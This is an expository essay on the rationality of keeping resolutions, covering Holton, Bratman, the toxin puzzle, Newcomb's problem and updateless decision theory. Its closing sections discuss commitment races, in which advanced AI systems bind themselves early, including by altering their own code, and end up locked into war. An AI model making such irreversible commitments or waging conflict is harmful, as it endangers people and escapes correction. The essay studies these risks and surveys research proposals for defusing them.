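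Ginet suggests a reason that fits temptation better. People who make an ordinary resolution judge that changing their minds later would be a "shift to error", so it is rational for them to hope that they won't reconsider. He offers this to explain how Weak Link can permit ordinary resolutions but not a resolution to drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle, where the later judgment would be correct. The explanation works well for the smoker who tells herself that one more won't hurt, but less well for Liam if the wedding teaches him something, because then his earlier judgment was less informed than his later one.

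### Regret

Bratman answers the argument by qualifying the standard view. He thinks it can be rational to keep a resolution against one's present ranking if it meets the no-regret condition. This requires that the person will be glad when the plan is complete if they stick with the resolution, and will regret it if they don't, both of which are true of Liam.

Holton objects to the no-regret condition with the case of Yuri, who has fallen in love with both Tonia and Lara. Whenever he sees Tonia, he feels sure he belongs with her and vows to stay, and the same happens with Lara. He keeps spending time with each of them, every commitment replaces the last, and everyone loses trust. All three recognize that it would be rational for him to persist with one of them, but he might not meet the condition. If he is contented by nature, he won't regret ending up with either, so he won't regret having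 broken a vow. If he is discontented, he will be unhappy with either, so he won't be glad to have kept one. If he is ambivalent, neither his gladness at keeping a vow nor his regret at breaking one will be stable.

The case seems to show that a resolution can be worth keeping even when there is no prospect of regret. A defender of Bratman could reply that even a contented Yuri would regret years of going back and forth, but this counts only against endless switching, and Yuri could always switch just once more. Holton himself thinks regret is a sign that someone has made a substantial mistake in what they chose, not what makes the choice irrational.

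Ferrero finds the two-tier account persuasive but thinks that Holton partly misreads Bratman. On Ferrero's reading, Bratman keeps the account in cases of temptation and asks what weight a resolution should have once temptation has led someone to reconsider. By then the habit of not reconsidering has failed, however rational it was, and regret would serve as a backup. Ferrero concludes that much of Holton's defense answers a challenge no one made, though he notes that Holton briefly considers this reading too.

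If Ferrero is right, Holton's and Bratman's views are mostly compatible. Holton explains why Liam should not reopen the question, and Bratman explains why Liam might still refuse the drink if he does. Holton says little about the second situation, except that the need to preserve willpower may sometimes be decisive.

Bratman's *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014) develops this second line of defense. It may be rational for a person to keep a resolution partly because they expect to regret giving in. That future regret matters to their present standpoint, and governing oneself means acting from that standpoint. This helps explain why regret that Liam doesn't yet feel should bear on what he does at the wedding.

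Bratman has also appealed to a concern for governing one's life over time, which gives people a further reason to follow their earlier plans. Rioux objects that this adds reasons against giving in that had nothing to do with the original decision. Liam resolved to stay sober to run well, and it would be better if he held out for that reason. The objection is fair against a general concern for self-governance, but less so against regret, since Liam expects to regret a bad race. The bigger difficulty for Bratman is someone like the contented Yuri, who expects no regret.

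### Whether resolutions give reasons to act

Bales and Handfield (2021) argue in *Resolutions provide reasons* that a resolution gives a person a reason to act on it, provided that the person formed it rationally and that it is still rational to keep it. Holton's account avoids this view. Their example is the Cookie Monster, who has resolved to eat cookies only on weekends. On Monday he badly wants one and wrongly believes that he can stop after one. If he holds out and someone asks why, he can simply answer that he resolved to.

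Bales and Handfield argue that people who treat their resolutions as reasons tend to do better by their own standards. Rational people are more likely to succeed than irrational ones, so this success is some evidence that resolutions are reasons. They admit that the argument also supports the habit of not reconsidering that Holton defends. They suggest that resolutions may give reasons only to people who can't stop themselves from reconsidering, just as eating sugar may give a diabetic, but not other people, a reason to inject insulin.

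Bales and Handfield use the two provisos to defend against bootstrapping. People can't usually rationally resolve to stab themselves, so such a resolution gives them no reason to do it. If someone resolves to take one of two equally good jobs and the other employer then raises its offer, the new information makes it irrational to keep the resolution. If neither offer changes, Bales and Handfield see nothing wrong with letting the resolution decide between the jobs. They could say the same about the date on which the smoker decides to quit.

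A resolution also seems to do more than add one item to the list of pros and cons. The Cookie Monster should set aside the taste of the cookie rather than weigh it against his resolution. Bales and Handfield therefore take resolutions to give what Joseph Raz calls second-order reasons, which change how much other reasons count. A friend's consent to a painful prank may similarly allow the prankster to disregard the fact that it will hurt a little.

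This view has an advantage over Holton's, because the reason still holds if the Cookie Monster reconsiders. But Bales and Handfield give no general account of when it is rational to keep a resolution, and doubt that a simple one exists. They therefore need something like Holton's rules of thumb as much as he does.

The two views also disagree about resolutions that people should not have made. In *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, Cohen and Handfield describe Rosemary, who judges on religious and moral grounds that she should not have an abortion, decides to have one anyway, and then backs out at the clinic because she fears the pain. They consider her weak-willed both times, even though she ends up doing what she thought best. They attribute the second failure to a lack of resolve, which they treat as a rational capacity separate from judging and deciding. Holton's account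 can agree about the second failure, since she had a reason not to reopen the question out of fear. On Bales and Handfield's account, her resolution gave her no reason to go through with the operation because she had formed it irrationally.

In *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, Sun also holds that resolutions give reasons to act, and compares them to promises. She starts from Sartre's gambler, who resolves to quit and finds the next day that his resolution doesn't restrain him. She says that being someone who follows through has advantages, but that one lapse seldom takes them away, so they can't explain why the gambler is irrational at the moment he sits down to play. She is arguing against Bratman, but the point also applies to the two-tier account. That account shows why it can be rational for the gambler to hold out, but it is less clear why giving in just once would be irrational.

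Sun thinks the gambler is irrational because he ignores a reason he created. Promises assure other people about what someone will do, and resolutions give people the same assurance about themselves. Nobody objects that promises bootstrap reasons into existence, so she thinks nobody should object when resolutions do. A promise to meet a flight no longer binds if the flight is canceled, and changed circumstances can release someone from a resolution in the same way. If someone resolves to do what they already have most reason not to do, the resolution gives them only a weak reason, which won't make the act rational. On judgment shift, she argues that when someone's present judgment is mistaken, acting against it may be more rational than following it.

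The comparison with promises has an obvious weakness. If someone makes a promise to a friend, only the friend can release them from it. The gambler made his resolution to himself, so he seems free to release himself as soon as he wants to play. Sun needs a reason why a tempted person lacks that authority, and Holton's reason against reconsidering would be one candidate.

### Temptation as evidence of bad judgment

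Rioux doesn't think a resolution needs to create any reasons. She compares Liam to Julia, who works out that she owes a friend $60 but knows she has taken a drug that is very likely to impair her arithmetic. The drug hasn't affected her and her answer is correct, but she still has evidence that she can't trust her reasoning, and she should take it into account. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence because it concerns how well someone is assessing the evidence rather than the question itself. Liam has similar evidence, since he knows that committed runners at parties often misjudge how much they should drink and regret it later.

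Rioux applies this even when Liam's new judgment is a proper response to what he has learned at the wedding. She argues that people have a fact as a reason only if they can also reliably recognize what it supports. Someone with no mathematical training may know the premises of a difficult proof without having a reason to believe its conclusion. Liam has evidence that temptation distorts his judgment, so he is in a similar position when he considers the attractions of the party, and he can use only the reasons he had before he arrived. He should return to his earlier judgment. If he doesn't, he still does better to refuse the drink.

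This account explains why Liam should hold out even after he has reconsidered, and it doesn't depend on regret. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) sketches a related argument, that a tempted person's disagreement with their resolute self may count against the judgment they make while tempted. Both arguments apply only where people have reason to distrust their later judgment. Rioux accepts this, and mentions a boy who resolves before adolescence never to fall for the charms of women. As a young man, he can reasonably think he is now the better judge.

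The account also doesn't fully explain why the smoker should keep to her date. She may be right that quitting next week would be as good as quitting today. If so, her problem is that she could make the same correct judgment every week, not that craving has spoiled her judgment about this cigarette.

### Whose standard the habit has to meet

Holton's defense of the resolute habit is that people who have it do better. Thoma asks by what standard. Many theories of rational choice assess actions by the agent's preferences, and in temptation the preferences change. Her example is someone deciding how many episodes of a TV show to watch during a coffee break:

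| Time | Preferences, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Before the break | One episode, none, two |
| After the first episode | Two episodes, one, none |
| After the second episode | One episode, none, two |

If she foresees that she will act on her preferences after the first episode, she will watch nothing, even though she always prefers one episode to none. A habit of keeping resolutions would let her watch one episode and stop. But after the first episode, the best habit by her current preferences is one that lets her watch another. If she still wants to stop after one episode tomorrow, she will prefer a habit of stopping that makes an exception for today. People who never make exceptions may do better in life, but she can prefer an exception to that policy too. Thoma concludes that the standard for judging habits shifts with the temptation, and that this is fatal to any two-tier account.

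Holton can reply that he judges habits by people's long-term goals, which a craving need not change. Thoma answers that the habit is then redundant. If the viewer's underlying goals throughout favor watching only one episode, she should stop after one because that serves them, however she manages it.

This goes too far in one respect, since the two-tier account also explains how Holton's smoker can stop without acting against her own judgment. Thoma herself allows an exception when several rankings fit a person's underlying goals equally well and a habit of sticking to one of them can prevent a result that is bad on all of them. She considers this a special case, but the smoker seems to be an example. The smoker's goal of giving up soon doesn't determine whether she should stop today or next week, and if she reopens the question every morning she may never stop. A resolution settles what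 her goals leave open, as resolutions about diets and deadlines probably often do too.

Liam can't use this defense, because the date of the marathon determines which night he has to stay sober. If running well still matters more to him at the wedding than drinking with his friends, he already has enough reason to refuse a drink. If it no longer does, Holton has to explain why the goals Liam had before the wedding should still decide whether his habit is a good one.

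## Commitments made before the moment of choice

Liam could avoid drinking at the wedding without any willpower by leaving before the bar opens. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Such external precommitment removes the tempting option or adds a penalty for taking it, and it works even if the person changes their mind. A resolution leaves the option available and adds no penalty, so it has to work through the person's own state of mind.

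Liam resolves to stay sober because staying sober will help him run. But people sometimes gain by being committed to an act that will do them no good. In such cases, it is less clear that refusing to reconsider can be rational.

### The toxin puzzle

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka and is quoted in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele 1992). An eccentric billionaire offers someone a vial of toxin that would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay them $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. They don't have to drink it to get the money, and Kavka's rules exclude outside devices such as a side bet.

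The money is a reason to intend to drink the toxin but not a reason to drink it, because by the afternoon the person will already have been paid or not. Drinking would then only make them ill for a day, so it would be rational to change their mind. But they can see this at midnight, so it seems they can't rationally form the intention. *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* describes what may be the most popular answer among philosophers, which is to argue that drinking is rational and that a person can therefore intend to drink. The paper concludes that this answer fails.

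In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton asks separately whether the person should reconsider the intention and whether they should revise it. He thinks that anyone who reconsiders after getting the money should revise. He is less sure whether they should reconsider, because two of his rules conflict. The intention no longer has a purpose once the money has arrived, which is a reason to reconsider it. But the intention is also a resolution, and it was supposed to overcome the same fear of illness that now prompts the person to reconsider.

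Holton sees that his defense of willpower, which rests on its general benefits, gives little support to not reconsidering in a one-off case. People almost never meet eccentric billionaires of this kind, so a habit of keeping pointless resolutions would not usually benefit them. Nor could someone recognize a toxin case and decide on the spot not to reconsider, since the habit has to be unreflective.

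Holton therefore imagines a world full of toxin cases, in which a perverse god gives the necessities of life to people who intend to undergo suffering that will be pointless by the time it comes. If people could form such intentions only by being resolute, parents would raise their children not to reconsider even pointless resolutions, and Holton thinks the children's habit would be perfectly rational. In his lecture notes, he adds that people may be unable by nature to form the intention, but that this would not make it irrational.

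The example shows that whether a habit is rational depends on the world people live in. It doesn't help someone in our world who meets the billionaire once. An extremely resolute person might win the million, but the same habit would make them carry out many ordinary resolutions that no longer served a purpose. Bratman has a simpler reason to reject drinking. Someone who drinks the toxin won't be glad afterwards that they did, and someone who doesn't drink it won't regret not doing so, so the case fails his no-regret condition.

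### Returning favors

Holton's more realistic example is an exchange of favors. Two people would each benefit if each did something onerous for the other, but one has to go first. Once she has helped, the other has what he wanted and no selfish reason to do his part. If she foresees this, she won't help, and neither benefits. Holton thinks rational people need to develop a tendency not to reconsider their resolutions to reciprocate, and to get others to recognize this tendency.

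The habit has much more support here than in the toxin puzzle, because people exchange favors all the time. It also fits our moral expectations of one another. We want someone who owes a favor to return it without thinking it over. If he stops to ask whether he should, he has had "one thought too many", even if he concludes that he should. In his lecture notes, Holton suggests that parents teach children something similar about promises, and about any case where the children have knowingly led someone to rely on them.

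The commitment can still give way to other considerations. The person should reconsider if something far more important comes up, or if he realizes that returning the favor would be seriously wrong.

### McClennen and Gauthier

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier go further than Holton in defending commitment. McClennen proposes resolute choice, in which a rational agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and then follows it. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the agent must be able to defend the plan both when making it and when acting on it, so the earlier self doesn't simply overrule the later one. This is possible because coordinating over time saves resources that matter to the agent at both times. McClennen therefore thinks following the plan is rational, whereas Holton defends only the habit of not reexamining it.

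Holton cites Gauthier for the view that when forming an intention is beneficial, it is rational to do whatever forming it requires, including not revising it. Gauthier thinks the benefits of having formed an intention can make it rational to carry it out even after reflection, but Holton thinks that in the toxin puzzle, anyone who reflects on whether to drink the toxin should refuse.

Parfit (2001) attacks Gauthier's view with the case of a man whose disposition to ignore threats once saved his life. Now someone threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. The disposition has done him more good than harm overall, so Gauthier's view seems to imply that he should keep the coconut and die. Parfit grants that loyalty to a disposition has some appeal in keeping promises, but sees little sense in it here. Holton can avoid this result because the man's life matters far more than a coconut,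 which gives him a reason to reconsider. But a person who gives in when a threat is bad enough gives other people a reason to make bad threats.

### Newcomb's problem

In his lecture notes, Holton brings up Newcomb's problem while discussing whether a smoker can treat refusing one cigarette as evidence that she will refuse others. People sometimes act to produce good news about themselves. In a 1984 experiment by Quattrone and Tversky, participants kept their hands in cold water for longer if this was supposed to indicate a strong heart, although it could not make their hearts stronger. Holton thinks the smoker is better placed, because if she refrains out of a wish to see herself as someone who can refrain, she has still refrained.

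Newcomb's problem is an extreme case of acting for the sake of such evidence. Box B contains $1,000, and Box A contains either $1 million or nothing. A person can take Box A alone or take both. The night before, a predictor who is right 99.9 percent of the time put the million in Box A only if he expected the person to take that box alone. The person's choice can't change what is in the boxes, so taking both always gets them $1,000 more than taking only Box A would. Yet people who take only Box A nearly always leave with a million.

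If the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of people, the two policies have these expected values in advance:

- **Taking one box:** 0.999 × $1,000,000 = $999,000
- **Taking both boxes:** 0.001 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $2,000

If someone could bind themselves before the prediction, and the predictor would detect this, they should therefore commit to taking one box. Even people who favor taking both boxes at the moment of choice can agree with that.

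Holton points out that Newcomb's problem, unlike the toxin puzzle, normally involves no prior commitment. He asks whether people who had committed themselves to taking one box would be irrational if they failed to reconsider when the time came, but he leaves the question open. His account seems to give the same divided answer as before. The extra $1,000 is exactly the temptation the resolution was meant to defeat, but by then the resolution has already had its effect, and the situation is again too rare to support a habit.

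Defenders of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem often say that the predictor just rewards irrational people. Holton considers a similar worry about his own appeal to success, that a god could arrange for unreasonable people to flourish. He tentatively replies that in such a world, the practically reasonable thing to do may be whatever earns the reward. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene also tests theories by how well their followers do. He argues that standard decision theory makes people less successful because those who follow it judge every choice from the moment of decision.

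### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory drops that requirement. It tells an agent to follow the policy judged best before the agent got its later information. A standard example is a thought experiment from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails.

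Paying now brings no benefit. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with zero for refusing. Someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if they refused to pay. Nesov excludes this by having Omega explain the game only after the toss. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on updateless decision theory, the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, recommend refusing at that point, although both would have recommended agreeing to pay beforehand.

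Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described a program that pays. It takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. Other parts of the world may run the same program, as Omega does when it predicts what the agent would do. The program chooses the output with the best expected results across all the places where it runs on that input, including situations the agent now knows are not its own.

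McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version that chooses a whole policy first. A policy *f* assigns an output to every possible input, and its expected utility is:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*)

The sum runs over possible histories *E*. U(*E*) is the value of a history, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent follows policy *f*. The agent finds the policy with the highest total and returns the output that policy assigns to the input it receives. In Nesov's example, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 and the policy of refusing has an expected value of zero, so the agent pays when it hears that the coin came up tails.

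Such an agent can still learn. Dai shows that when predicting draws from an urn of five red and five white balls, its best policy is to follow the proportion of red balls left, as it would with ordinary updating. But its choices depend heavily on what it believed at the start. In the comments on Nesov's post, readers imagined a second predictor who gives $10,000 only to people who would refuse Omega. If the agent has a chance *p* of meeting this predictor instead, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so it should refuse if *p* is more than about one-third.

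*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recasts the theory as one general precommitment to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. The post compares this idea with the views of McClennen, Gauthier and Bratman, but not with Holton's. The main difference from Holton seems to be that an updateless agent can reconsider as often as it likes and still endorse paying, because it continues to judge the policy from before the toss. If Holton's agent reconsidered, he would judge paying by what it can achieve now, so his commitment is safe only if he doesn't reconsider. In Nesov's example he has no resolution to keep, because he learns about the game too late to make one.

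The post's main example shows how this stability can be harmful. Someone alone at the end of the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right box will cover the room in glitter, which they will spend hours cleaning up. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if it expected them to choose the right box, and otherwise has left it empty. They can see the bomb. Under functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, they should take the left box and burn to death, because a policy of taking it, judged in advance, almost certainly avoids the cleaning. In the post, the person panics, reconsiders for more than an hour and takes the bomb out of loyalty to their past self. Many philosophers regard this as a decisive objection to the theory. Under Holton's rules, the person could reconsider and choose the glitter.

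### Commitment races

If committing in advance is useful, everyone has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences can end up racing to commit. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

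An agent commits "first" if it makes its commitments before learning about the other's, even if it does so later in time. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and he worries that advanced AI systems will do this before they have thought enough. He imagines two systems that decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. Each counts it as bullying to demand more than its formula for a fair division allows, but their formulas differ. When they meet years later, they are locked into war.

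One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that they would all benefit if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by committing sooner. Another objection is that people rarely make ruinous threats. He replies that an AI could bind itself much more firmly than a person can, just by altering its code.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of updateless reasoning, objected in comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can decide in advance how to respond to whatever it learns. The post's author agreed, but replied that agents with different starting beliefs will decide this differently and may still clash. Greater intelligence may not help, because it makes agents better both at coordinating and at finding ways to take a larger share.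 *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) suggested that a superintelligent AI could avoid being influenced by a rival by committing itself before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that the proposal could keep a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster.

Other researchers have tried to make commitments less dangerous. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes that when agents become aware of a possibility they had never considered, they reassess a commitment by asking what they would have committed to if they had known of it. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, starts from two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 percent of some resource before either can see what the other has done. The agenda looks for safe Pareto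 improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study versions of these improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards.

One proposal in the agenda is a renegotiation program. An agent with this program makes its original demand, but if the demands conflict and the other agent also has one, both propose outcomes that are better for each of them than fighting, and they accept if their proposals match. A reader objected that smart agents could solve the problem without this. As the agenda's author understands the reader's proposal, smart agents would adopt a policy that leads to a fair split with anyone who responds to it in their own best interest, and that avoids total ruin with anyone who doesn't. Nobody who knew of the policy would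 have a reason to threaten them. The author replied that the other side might already have committed itself, expecting the smart agents to use a different policy.

Holton wrote before this debate, but his idea of a firm yet defeasible commitment is relevant to it. Suppose the two AIs held to their demands in the way he thinks people should return favors. When they found that the demands added up to 120 percent, the prospect of war would be important enough for both to reconsider. Defeasibility also protects agents from commitments they made in ignorance. Kokotajlo says that when he first heard of updatelessness he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he could not really bind himself.

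But defeasible commitments wouldn't stop the race. A driver who will reconsider when she sees her opponent throw out the steering wheel will swerve, so an opponent who knows this has every reason to throw it out. Holton's rules also conflict here, as they do in the toxin puzzle. The other driver's refusal to yield is the pressure her commitment was meant to withstand, but it also shows that the commitment has failed in its purpose. And she can't rely on a well-tested habit if the race has pushed her to commit before she has any experience of such conflicts.

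A renegotiation program addresses part of this problem by fixing in advance what can be reopened. The agent will reconsider whether to fight but not how much to demand, so an opponent doesn't gain a larger share by being stubborn. According to the agenda, agents may be tempted to demand more from the start if conflict becomes less harmful. Both sides must also have left room for renegotiation, which an agent that commits in a hurry may not have done.
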